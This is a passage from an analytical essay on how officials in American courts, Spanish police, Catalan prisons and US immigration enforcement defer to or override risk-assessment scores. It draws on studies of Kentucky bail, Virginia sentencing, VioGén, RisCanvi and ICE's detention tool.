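Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, examined more than a million Kentucky cases in her 2018 article *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. In the first months after the law, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson told the news site that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

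The law increased releases from jail by much less than the change in bail suggests. In a policy brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only 4. Many of the defendants whom judges newly excused from money bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway.

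A 13-point jump is a net shift of about 130 decisions per 1,000 cases toward the recommendation, more than twice the 56 in Dane County. By 2016 the shift was below 65, so judges overrode the recommendation more often as they got used to it.

One reason may be habit. Judges had been requiring money bail for most defendants for years before the legislature advised against it, and officials can reject a new recommendation out of habit as easily as they can follow an old one. The third premise of the erosion argument, that departing from the recommendation is burdensome, also barely applied in Kentucky. A judge who can override the law's advice with two words on the phone saves almost no time by agreeing. Kentucky is therefore evidence against the idea that familiarity alone produces deference, but it doesn't show what would happen in a court where disagreeing takes half an hour.

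The decline is harder to interpret because Kentucky stopped using the 2011 checklist at the end of June 2013, and the later figures come from a period with a different tool. Some judges may have trusted the new tool less, but the change alone would not explain why they drifted back toward their old practice in particular.

### The recommendation apart from the score

Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which one changed the decisions. Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, used Kentucky to separate their effects because judges there had access to risk levels before a law introduced the recommendation. The study covers about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. It leaves out minor offenses for which the same law had police issue citations instead of making arrests, so that the mix of cases wouldn't change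 when the recommendation was introduced.

Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which got the new recommendation, with high-risk cases, which didn't. The share of cases given bail without money rose about 15 percentage points in the first group, from 31 percent, with no similar rise in the high-risk group. That increase moved judges about a fifth of the way from their old practice to full compliance. After the law, they still required money or ordered detention in more than half of the cases where the state advised them not to.

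The 15 points could overstate the effect of the recommendation. Before the law, some judges may have set bail without hearing the risk level at all, and for them the level was new information. To deal with this, Albright looked at people whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. The table gives the estimated gap, in percentage points, between how often the people just below each cutoff and those just above it got bail without money:

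| Cutoff | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

Before the law, the gap at the higher cutoff had two causes. The officer called one person "moderate" and a nearly identical person "high," and people just above the cutoff were more likely to have a felony conviction. After the law, there was a third cause, because only people below the cutoff were recommended for release without money. If nothing else changed, that recommendation accounts for the extra 6.2 points.

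The lower cutoff shows whether anything else did change. People on both sides of it got the same recommendation, so only the label differed. The gap there before the law was 80 percent as large as the gap afterward, which suggests that judges had been using the risk levels in about 80 percent of cases. Let *L* be the effect of the label at the higher cutoff and *F* the effect of the additional felony convictions, both in percentage points. Before the law, the gap was

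0.8*L* + *F* = 6.5

Neither effect should be negative, so *L* can be at most 8.1. The effect of the recommendation alone is

*R* = 6.2 − 0.2*L*

which puts it between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 percent of people just above the cutoff got bail without money, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions in these borderline cases by roughly 30 to 40 percent. The estimates from before the law are noisy, because they come from less than three months of cases.

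Another check uses the easiest cases, people with no risk factors who faced only misdemeanor charges. Judges could see without a formula that these defendants were low risk, yet about a third of them had faced money bail or detention. The recommendation made lenient bail 14 to 15 percentage points more common for this group too, so many judges changed their decisions even though they learned almost nothing new about the defendants.

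Albright notes a precedent from sentencing guidelines, an older kind of advisory formula. In a 2012 study, Bushway, Owens and Piehl examined cases in which officials had miscalculated the recommended sentence, and found that the wrongly high or low recommendations affected the actual sentences. This is close to automation bias, even though a person had filled in the guidelines worksheet, because anyone who redid the arithmetic could have caught the error.

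### Cover for a lenient mistake

Albright explains the effect of the recommendation with a model of the judge's own costs. In the model, a judge sets money bail when

*d* × *J* < *m* × *B*

Here *d* is the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, *J* is the downside for the judge of having jailed him, *m* is the chance that he misses court or gets arrested if released without money bail, and *B* is the blame the judge then faces. Under the model's assumptions, the judge escapes blame if the defendant pays and gets arrested anyway, because the arrest makes strictness look justified.

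Suppose the Kentucky judge deciding Daniel's bail thinks *d* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.3, and suppose *J* is 1 and *B* is 2. The judge's expected loss is 0.5 from money bail (*d* × *J*) and 0.6 from leniency (*m* × *B*), so the judge sets money bail. The legislature then recommends release, which the judge can cite to reporters. If that lowers *B* to 1.5, the expected loss from leniency falls to 0.45 and the judge releases Daniel, even though the judge's estimate of his risk is still 0.3.

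Officials do talk this way. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A recommendation can also add to the blame an official faces. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail had been out of line with the risk assessment.

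The Kentucky figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing meant they didn't have to state a reason. Either motive would produce the same jump. The study does, however, make it unlikely that better predictions were the main cause.

If fear of blame explains the tool's influence, that influence may not always reduce an official's authority. Some Kentucky judges may have wanted to release people like Daniel but been afraid to. A recommendation to release would have made it easier for those judges to act on their own view of the case, which is closer to a gain in effective authority than a loss. A recommendation to detain would have made it harder. Two tools could therefore change the same number of decisions but have opposite effects on judges' freedom to decide.

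The blame explanation also doesn't account for the later decline, since judges could still point to the law in 2016. Perhaps they found that it protected them less than they had hoped.

In an earlier study from 2019, reported by The Intercept, Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with moderate scores. The recommendation in those cases was lenient, so judges who used their freedom to override it usually required money bail, a burden that fell more often on Black defendants. This looks like the selective adherence described earlier.

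### Virginia's box on the cover sheet

Virginia introduced its tool at sentencing, which comes later than bail and serves more purposes. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. The tool's 25 percent target, described earlier, was meant to free the prison beds these changes would require. After a pilot in six court circuits, the tool went statewide in July 2002. It applies to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses if they have no violent convictions and the state's sentencing guidelines already recommend jail or prison.

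The score predicts whether someone will be convicted of a new felony within three years. In the original version, being under 30 added 13 points, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult added only 9. Sex, employment and marital status counted too. If the total fell below the cutoff, the person filling in the worksheet ticked a box on the cover page labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment." This diversion meant probation instead of jail, or either probation or a shorter jail term instead of prison.

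A judge must write a justification for any sentence outside the guidelines. When that box is ticked, both diversion and the original jail or prison term count as inside them, so a judge can ignore the tick without explaining why. A judge who wants to divert someone whose box is empty generally has to explain the departure in writing.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), the main study of the tool, found that Virginia's judges overrode 57 percent of the recommendations for diversion and 27 percent of the recommendations against it. In Dane County and the other pretrial courts described earlier, by contrast, officials rejected harsh advice more readily than lenient advice. One would expect Virginia's pattern from the paperwork, but the judges may also have thought that many of these crimes deserved punishment whatever the risk of reoffending.

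### Sentences moved, but the total didn't

In the working paper behind that article, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) measured the tool's influence by comparing people whose scores fell just above and just below the cutoff, as in the mid-Atlantic study. To find the tool's overall effect, they also compared eligible defendants before and after 2002 with defendants it didn't cover.

They did the same for a second tool, which Virginia had introduced in 2001 for sex offenses. It could only make the guidelines harsher, raising the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 percent depending on the score.

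| | Nonviolent offenses | Sex offenses |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool could recommend | Less time, or none, for low scores | More time for high scores |
| Effect of landing on the harsher side of the cutoff | 6 points more likely to be locked up, sentence about 23% longer | 6 points more likely to be locked up, sentence about 34% longer |
| Overall effect of adopting the tool | No change in incarceration or sentence length | 5 points less likely to be locked up, sentence about 24% shorter (rape cases) |

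The last row is nearly the opposite of what the state intended. Judges and prosecutors seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as advice too. Nonviolent defendants who were not recommended for diversion looked riskier than before, so their harsher sentences canceled out the milder ones for defendants who were recommended. In rape cases, defendants without a recommendation for more time looked less risky, and there were enough of them to lower the average.

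Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the tool may also have protected judges from political blame, much as the recommendation did in Kentucky. In interviews, many judges brought up the imbalance of blame described earlier. The researchers call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis," after a prisoner whose crimes featured in political attack ads in the 1980s, but they did not test it directly.

The policy team therefore had less control over the outcome than its control of the cutoff implied. The cutoff determined whose box was ticked, but judges and prosecutors chose how to interpret an empty box.

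### Leniency for the young

Although sentences became lighter for people with low scores and heavier for people with high ones, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that fewer people went on to commit new crimes. They rule out the explanation that prison made the higher-risk people more dangerous, because for up to seven years after sentencing, people who were locked up had fewer new convictions than similar people who weren't. Part of the reason was that the tool predicted reoffending poorly. Even under ideal conditions, predictions from the available facts explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended.

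Judges also weighed youth differently from the tool. Among people facing the same guideline sentence, defendants aged 23 or older were 15 percentage points more likely than younger ones to be classified as low-risk. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, on the view that immature people are less to blame. Relative to older defendants, adopting the tool made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up and increased their sentences by 12 percent. If judges had fully complied with the tool, those increases would have been 15 points and 53 percent.

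By the tests set out earlier, these are some of the best overrides in the evidence on courts. The judges had the facts and a relevant reason that a prediction formula couldn't weigh. A researcher who counted only reoffending would record many of these decisions as mistakes, since young people do reoffend more. Stevenson and Doleac therefore think earlier studies may have exaggerated how badly judges predict. This objection is stronger at sentencing than in the mid-Atlantic bail court, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

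In exercising the same discretion, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Black defendants were already 11 percentage points less likely to be classified as low-risk than white defendants with the same guideline sentence, mainly because of differences in earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect of the tool on racial gaps across the state, though their estimates can't exclude a moderate increase in sentence length. The gaps did widen in the courts where the tool had the most influence.

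In the published study's simulation, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize it, following every diversion recommendation would have reduced incarceration, shortened sentences and slightly increased reoffending. The legislature had wanted roughly that trade-off. Judges who ignored the recommendations were keeping people in jail whom the state had been prepared to divert.

### Large differences between judges

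*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found that Virginia's tool classified 46 percent of eligible offenders as low risk in 2016, and that 42 percent of those received an alternative sentence. That is about 19 percent of everyone eligible, below the original goal of 25 percent, although judges also diverted some people without a recommendation. Use of the tool varied very widely between judges and between circuits.

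Their survey of Virginia's judges helps explain why. A strong majority agreed that sentencing in these cases should consider the risk of reoffending, but a sizable minority were very uncomfortable with using the tool. One judge admitted to paying "very little attention" to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Some judges weren't fully aware that the assessment was available, and the state had given them almost no training in it.

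Most judges also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. This changes what many overrides mean. A judge who agrees that someone should go to drug treatment, but sits in a county with no treatment places, may send that person to jail. The records would then show an override, even though the judge agreed with the recommendation and had little choice. Related research by Garrett and colleagues, which Stevenson and Doleac cite, suggests that judges are more likely to divert low-risk people in counties that offer an alternative such as mental health treatment.

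Judges in Virginia sometimes had no risk score to consider. Only about 70 percent of the people who appeared eligible had an assessment. Gaps in the data explain part of the shortfall, but the state's sentencing commission told the researchers that staff were less likely to complete the form when a prosecutor had already negotiated a plea with a fixed sentence. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas. A judge can reject an agreed sentence but must then hand the case to a colleague. When the sentence was negotiated, prosecutors may have limited the tool's influence more than judges did.

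### Does influence fade?

Stevenson and Doleac report that judges appeared to use the Virginia scores less over time, and they infer that judges didn't find them useful. In 2013 the state removed employment and other social facts from the formula, and the researchers found no sign that incarceration rates, sentence lengths, racial gaps or reoffending changed. This also suggests that judges weren't following the scores closely, unless the new formula gave nearly everyone the same recommendation as the old one.

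Judges followed 42 percent of diversion recommendations in 2016, almost the same as the 43 percent in the published study. But as the two hypothetical courts showed, that rate can hold steady while the recommendations lose influence.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the Virginia result that fears of automation bias in court should ease, though they also ask for more studies that follow judges over time. Results from Kentucky support their conclusion, as do those from New York City, where agreement with release recommendations declined between 2021 and 2023. This is fairly convincing evidence about these courts, because the three places have different laws and studied different decisions, yet the trend in each was the opposite of what the erosion argument implies.

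These states provide only limited evidence that advice from risk scores generally loses influence over time. In Kentucky, New York and Virginia's nonviolent cases, the advice that lost influence was lenient, so fear of blame also pushed judges to depart from it. That same fear would push judges to follow advice to detain people, and the evidence from these states doesn't show whether such advice would lose influence too. Virginia's sex offense tool did give harsh advice, but there were too few cases to study closely how judges used it.

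Judges were also hard to pressure into following the tools. Kentucky elects its judges, and Virginia's legislature chooses its judges for eight-year terms. Since 2009, Virginia has formally considered judges' compliance with the sentencing guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them. But a prison term counts as compliant even when the tool recommends diversion, so the review gives judges little reason to follow the tool.

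Simple checklists may lose influence because they add little to a judge's own assessment, a limitation that better systems wouldn't share. A Virginia judge could see from the worksheet that the score consisted largely of age and criminal record, and reasonably give it little weight. If a system detected things that the judge had missed and its predictions proved accurate, judges might rely on it more.

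The Kentucky record also covers less than five years after the law, which is too short to test whether human authority weakens as experienced judges retire. Kentucky's much longer use of risk scores gives a small hint about lasting effects. The new recommendation lost much of its effect within five years, but the labels on the familiar score still affected decisions after 35 years of scoring. Judges treated people just above and just below the line between low and moderate risk differently, by 8 to 10 percentage points, although those people were nearly the same.

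Some of the apparent decline in the tool's influence in Virginia may have occurred because judges had absorbed its way of weighing a case. They would then treat people on either side of the cutoff alike, so the cutoff would seem to matter less. But this is unlikely, because judges remained lenient toward young people even though youth was among the factors that added most to the risk score. The explanation doesn't fit Kentucky at all, because judges there moved back toward money bail, which the law advised against.

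Reformers can also restrict judges' independence. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that a risk tool is unlikely to achieve reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from its recommendations. Garrett and Monahan want clearer presentation of risk information, more structure in how judges use it, and continuing oversight through judicial review and independent research. Each proposal has a sound purpose, and the overrides in both states kept people in jail whom legislators had meant to release. But a penalty for departing from the recommendation would also apply to a judge who does so to spare a 19-year-old from prison.

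## Police, prison and immigration staff who rarely depart from the score

Judges in American courts often reject what a tool recommends, but staff in some government agencies seem to do so far less often. Spanish police keep about 95 percent of the risk scores their software gives women who report violent partners. An official in Catalonia has said that staff in the region's prisons agree with their tool's scores at least 95 percent of the time. American immigration officers have almost never released anyone their tool recommended detaining. The Spanish and Catalan figures measure how often staff change the score itself, while the immigration figures measure how often officers' decisions differ from a recommendation.

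Agreement this high could mean that staff have stopped using their authority. But they might have reached the same decisions without the score, or the agency might have rewritten the tool until it matched what staff were already doing, as happened in immigration detention.

### How Spanish police score partner violence

The VioGén software, in use since 2007, covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes how it works. When a woman reports an assault by a partner or former partner, an officer goes through an online form with her. The form has had between 35 and 39 items, depending on the version, on matters such as earlier use of weapons, the man's jealousy or drug use, and whether the woman is pregnant or depends on him for money. The officer marks each item as present or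 absent, using her answers, police databases and witnesses. A formula that weights some items more than others then produces a risk level.

That level determines her protection. At the lowest level, officers check on her from time to time, and at the highest they may guard her home or track the man's movements. Officers repeat the assessment at intervals with a second form, and prosecutors and judges also receive the result.

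The official guide for officers, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), describes the assessment as an aid to a professional's decision. Officers who think the level is too low can raise it by hand, but they seldom do. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. Officials gave about the same figure to *The New York Times* for a 2024 investigation, which The Star also published, and it appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit. Both may have taken the figure from the 2014 study, so it is better evidence about the early 2010s than about the present.

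In 2019 the Interior Ministry added a second calculation to VioGén that estimates the risk of a lethal attack and can raise a woman's level automatically. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled, according to Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create the tool. Officers had rarely raised a score, but the people who maintained the formula moved many women to a higher level at once by changing it.

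### Homicides after low scores

In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. Neighbors who had heard her screams told the *Times* that nobody had interviewed them. Nobody had interviewed administrators at her children's school either, though staff there had seen signs of trouble. The reassuring score may have caused this error of omission, or the police may have been hasty and would have done the same without any software.

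The *Times* found judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The tool had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Those are serious misses, but most women receive one of these two levels, which covered 83 percent of active cases in 2024. If the share was similar throughout, 44 percent of the killings came from the 17 percent of cases with higher levels. A woman at a higher level would then have been roughly four times as likely to be killed, even with more protection, so the score did help identify women in greater danger. The Interior Ministry says that some killings took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others.

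Killings are also extremely rare. About 0.03 percent of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment, so an officer who raised every doubtful score would still correctly anticipate very few homicides. We therefore can't infer from the 55 deaths how many scores officers should have changed without knowing what the officers in each case knew or could easily have found out.

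One case shows how hard it can be to tell the officer's decision from the software's. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her. According to the *Times*, VioGén rated her risk as negligible, and a judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's clean record. He killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a September 2020 judgment against the Interior Ministry that appears to concern the same case. In that account, the algorithm rated the risk "low," and the officers recorded the next level down, "not appreciated," without making further inquiries. If the cases are the same, the officers had wrongly lowered the software's rating, and the judge then treated their rating as the software's.

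### What the 2025 overhaul changed

Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) introduced a new protocol in January 2025. Under the new system, VioGén 2, the software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information about her, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Four risk levels remain, from low to extreme, and Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) reports that each requires protective measures.

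Officers can no longer move a woman from "low" to "not appreciated," because the bottom level has been removed. A mistake by either an officer or the software can therefore no longer leave her rated below "low." Because protective measures are mandatory, accepting a score also largely determines what protection she gets. Officers can still overrule the software when the evidence warrants it, and are taught that they can, but the reported changes give them no obvious new reason to do so more often.

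### Validators in Catalan prisons

About 750 people work daily with RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool on which Portela and colleagues based their experiment, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. They include psychologists, criminologists and social workers, who interview each prisoner at least every six months and record the risk factors. Violent offenders are assessed on the full set of 43 items. Other prisoners start with a 10-item version and move to the full one if the result is high risk or staff think it necessary. About 100 of the 750 are validators, who decide whether the algorithm's risk level fits the information their colleagues entered.

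Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said that the algorithm's result matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more." This is his estimate, not a published count. He also stressed that a high score does not keep a prisoner inside and a low one does not guarantee release. Staff could therefore agree with nearly every score and still use their own judgment about leave and parole. Checking this would require comparing scores with those later decisions.

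Performance figures from 2014 give a rough idea of how accurate the ratings reviewed by validators were. The tool had rated 77 percent of the prisoners who reoffended as medium or high risk, along with 43 percent of those who didn't, and 82 percent of its warnings were false alarms. These figures imply that of every 100 prisoners, about 47 got a warning and about 38 of those did not reoffend. Validators who changed 5 risk levels in 100 would have left at least 33 of the 38 false alarms in place. The department has since adjusted the cutoffs to reduce false alarms, and validators may have had no way of knowing which warnings were wrong. Even so, validators who change so few risk levels can't correct most of the errors when a tool makes this many.

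Most other Spanish prisons use an older instrument for temporary release, the Table of Risk Variables, which dates from the 1990s. It combines about ten facts, including foreign nationality, drug dependence and earlier escapes, into a score for the risk that a prisoner will misuse leave. A treatment board considers the score along with other reports, and a judge can review a refusal. Staff who joined a prison in the past thirty years may never have decided on leave without the table. Normalization would be hardest to detect in this situation, because few people remember how they made these decisions before.

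### An immigration tool that learned from its users

Immigration detention in the United States is civil. Its legal purpose is to make sure that people attend their hearings and leave if a court orders them to, not to punish them. The decision to detain someone resembles a bail decision because it depends on whether the person is dangerous or likely to flee, but officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and their supervisors make it.

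ICE piloted the Risk Classification Assessment in 2012 and introduced it nationwide in January 2013. The Obama administration hoped it would nudge officers toward less detention. An officer asks as many as 178 questions, which adds 15 to 30 minutes to an interview. The tool rates danger to the public and risk of flight separately as low, medium or high, and a matrix converts the two ratings into a recommendation. A supervisor makes the final decision and must justify any override in writing.

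At first, staff often overrode the tool. *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, counted 49,861 overrides in 228,095 cases up to the end of 2013, or 21.9 percent. In 41,971 of the 228,095 cases, the tool made no recommendation and a supervisor decided. Excluding those cases, the override rate was about 27 percent, well above the 18 percent among judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

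ICE told the inspector general that changes to the tool had cut the override rate to 7.6 percent between January and August 2014. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, quote a January 2014 memo in which ICE headquarters said it was changing the scoring to fit decisions officers were already making, partly so that supervisors would need to override it less. The drop is therefore weak evidence that officers had learned to defer to the tool. The inspector general objected that a lower override rate does not show whether the tool gives officers better information.

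Some of the fall may instead be due to a policy change in August 2013, when ICE made the recommendation to detain automatic in fast-track deportation cases and let field offices skip the usual approval steps. Officers had little left to override in those cases.

The tool went through 19 versions between 2012 and 2016. Koulish and Evans reconstruct the matrix for the three main periods, and these rows show how the recommendation changed for people with the same pair of risk levels:

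| Danger / flight risk | 2012–2013 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low / low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low / medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Medium / medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond |
| High / low | Detain with bond | Detain with bond | Detain without bond |

ICE also changed how it assigned risk levels. In 2013, someone whose only offense was a conviction for drug possession in the past five years scored 2 points for danger, which was low. From January 2014 the same conviction scored 4, and ICE had lowered the top of the low range from 4 to 3, so the person was now a medium risk. If the person's flight risk was low, the recommendation changed from release to leaving the decision to a supervisor.

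### The day the release recommendation disappeared

On June 5, 2017, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. The tool could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, which it did two-thirds less often than before. As a result, it recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the tool's influence with a regression discontinuity in time, which estimates the trend in releases on each side of this date and tests for a sudden step between them. People who entered custody a few days before the change should resemble those who entered a few days after. An effect of the software should appear as a step, whereas a gradual hardening of policy under the new Trump administration would appear as a slope. The main risk is that something else affecting releases changed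 on the same day.

The chance of release, including release on bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. In 1,000 cases, that is about 50 people whom officers would have released in May but detained in June. The net shift in Dane County was similar, at 56 decisions in 1,000, but the drop here cut releases in half.

Hausman found that after the tool changed, officers overrode its advice to detain only slightly more often. Overrides would have risen sharply if officers had kept to their earlier judgment. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers who decided to release someone against the advice. This is close to what the erosion account predicts when a tool changes.

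ICE changed the flight-risk scores when it removed the option to recommend release, and Hausman can't separate the effects of the two changes. Some officers may therefore have responded to what looked like new information. But removing the option gave them no information about whether any particular person would flee.

Officers and supervisors still had the legal power to release people. Yet for the 50 people in each 1,000, the staff who edited the software had more say over the result than the officers who handled the cases. A published order to detain more people would have been easier for outsiders to notice and challenge. Hausman suggests that agencies make such changes openly, whether or not they use an algorithm to carry them out.

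In Kentucky, much of the effect of a new recommendation had faded within five years. There is less sign of such fading at ICE. According to Koulish and Evans, officers in its New York office detained without bond about 35 percent of people with low danger and low flight risk in 2014, and 100 percent by 2018. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarizes a later inspection, which found that in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ICE released only 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, or about 3.5 percent.

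### Did officers follow the tool or shape it?

Koulish and Evans instead emphasize officers' dissent. On their account, frontline staff opposed the tool's leniency from the start, overrode it, and got headquarters to rewrite it. After President Trump took office, the override rate for people with a low danger score rose from about 15 percent in February 2017 to almost 40 percent in May. It dropped quickly in June, when the tool stopped recommending release. They read this as officers training the algorithm through their dissent.

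In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) examined 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016 and found the same preference for detention. Under the version in use before the 2016 election, staff dissented from about 20 percent of low danger ratings and under 2 percent of high ones. On September 26, 2016, the officers' union endorsed Trump. Dissent from low ratings, which averaged 26 percent over the surrounding weeks, reached 43.5 percent the next day and 53.1 percent the day after. There were a little over 100 such ratings on an average day, so a jump that large is unlikely to be chance. It was also short-lived, and the union's announcement can hardly have changed the risk these people posed.

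In these data, dissent also changed while the tool stayed the same. In the year after the 2012 election, officers' overall dissent fell from about 30 percent to a little over 15 percent under a single version of the tool. The erosion argument predicts this decline, and Koulish and Calvo accept that officers may have been getting used to the tool. But under another unchanged version, dissent rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. The mix of cases changed too, so neither trend measures habit alone. Still, if officers had become used to agreeing, they readily disagreed again when they had a political reason to.

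The memo is direct evidence that officers' decisions shaped the tool in 2014. The evidence for 2017 is weaker because the new administration wanted more detention, which could explain both the officers' overrides in the spring and the edit in June, even if the overrides didn't cause the edit.

Officers' preferences alone cannot explain Hausman's result. If officers had already been detaining everyone they wanted to detain, removing the release recommendation would have changed nothing, but releases fell by half. Officers as a group seem to have pushed the tool toward detention, and the revised tool then constrained colleagues who would still have released some people. The change reduced effective authority only for officers who wanted to make exceptions, because a supervisor was now more likely to reverse their decisions.

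### Other reasons for high agreement

Some ICE decisions matched the tool because the law left little choice. Koulish and Evans estimate that Congress had made detention mandatory for about 18 percent of people in custody, based on criminal records or similar grounds. Almost 55 percent were in fast-track procedures, in which nearly everyone stayed in detention. Agreement in such cases is weak evidence that an officer trusts the score. The override rate for the whole agency will therefore look low even if officers think hard about the remaining cases.

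Staff may also agree with a score because they would have reached it without help. In VioGén, 83 percent of active cases carry one of the lowest ratings, so an officer who thought nearly every woman faced little risk would usually agree with the software without relying on it. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher on AI and human decisions, told the *Times* that people should state their own decision before they see the software's. This would also help show whether staff rely on the score.

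Staff may also be able to change a score in only one direction. AlgorithmWatch and Eticas say that officers can raise the risk level VioGén assigns, but mention no power to lower it. Suppose officers think 5 scores in 100 are too high and 5 are too low. If they can only raise scores, the records will show 5 changes and 95 agreements, even though officers disagreed with 10 scores. The case in which officers apparently lowered a score shows that practice has not always matched this description.

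Staff also influence a score through the answers they enter. An officer who believes that a woman is in danger can count an ambiguous remark as a threat, and one who doubts her can leave the item blank. This influence is hard to see because either officer can then accept the result and appear to defer to the software. It can also easily go wrong. Over 80 percent of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire, which many victims answer in shock. A woman named Luz told the *Times* that she repeatedly got low scores because she was afraid to tell everything to local officers, some of whom she knew. With a specialist lawyer's help, she gave a fuller account and received the highest rating.

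Staff can also avoid the tool. In fiscal year 2023, ICE did not complete an assessment for a third of the people it detained. The Newark and New York offices completed all required assessments, while Denver completed about a quarter. Officers in Houston, where the completion rate was also low, told inspectors that each field office could "do things their way." The 3.5 percent override rate excludes people who were never assessed, so it understates how often officers decided without the tool's recommendation.

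*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) comes closer to testing deference directly, by examining decisions by child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate, and a tool scores each family from government records. Because of a technical fault, staff sometimes saw a wrong score, which the researchers could later compare with the right one. Staff departed from the tool's advice more often when the score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval.

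These workers were agency employees with supervisors, and disagreeing with the score took effort, yet they still caught some of its errors. They could compare the score with what the caller had just told them, which the formula did not use. The result shows that staff can agree with a tool most of the time and still be checking it, and that working under a supervisor doesn't by itself prevent this. It doesn't show that they caught most errors, or that Spanish police would do as well.

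### Agency staff and judges

To see whether independent officials do depart from scores more, Hausman compares ICE officers with the judges in two of the studies described earlier:

| Who decides | Rejected lenient advice | Rejected harsh advice |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judges, mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Sentencing judges, Virginia | 57% | 27% |
| ICE officers, before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never |

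ICE officers rejected lenient advice about as freely as Virginia's judges did. But they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, and Hausman knows of no court where judges do the same. General trust in algorithms can't explain this pattern, because officers who trusted the tool would also have followed its advice to release people.

Hausman suggests that officers may rarely depart from the score because they lack independence. A bail judge who releases someone against a tool's advice doesn't need a supervisor to agree, but an ICE officer does. Hausman also cites research showing that police respond strongly to small changes in procedure. When New York City's police department required more paperwork for street stops, officers made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches turned up contraband. As the erosion argument predicts, officers made a decision less often when it took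 more work, but the added work also seems to have discouraged the weakest stops.

ICE's inspectors have looked for weak justifications mainly in decisions to release people against the tool's advice. In a sample of 266 people released this way, they judged the written justification inadequate in 71 percent of cases. They recommended a formal policy on how officers should document their decisions, especially when they depart from the tool. Good documentation would help anyone who later reviewed a release. But when a tool recommends detention for nearly everyone, such a policy would place most of the extra work on officers who want to release someone.

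Workload explains less of the contrast than one might expect. A commander in Seville told the *Times* that his province gets about 20 new cases of partner violence a day, and that in some places a single officer is responsible for more than 100 women. These officers have little time to question a score. But the mid-Atlantic judges were also rushed, and they still rejected much of the advice to detain. At ICE, officers who disagreed with the tool tended to favor detention. Koulish and Calvo found that larger caseloads were associated with a weaker tendency under one version of the tool and a stronger one under another.

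Fear of blame better explains why ICE officers follow the score than why Spanish police do. An ICE officer who follows advice to detain risks little, but a Spanish officer who accepts a low score could face an inquiry if the woman dies, so fear of blame ought to make Spanish officers raise scores often. Perhaps they don't because a higher risk level commits colleagues to patrols that the station can't easily provide. The software may also protect them from blame. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on such tools, told the *Times* that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police" of responsibility for assessing the situation. Agudo thinks officers still get blamed, because people credit the system when it succeeds and fault the human monitor when it fails.

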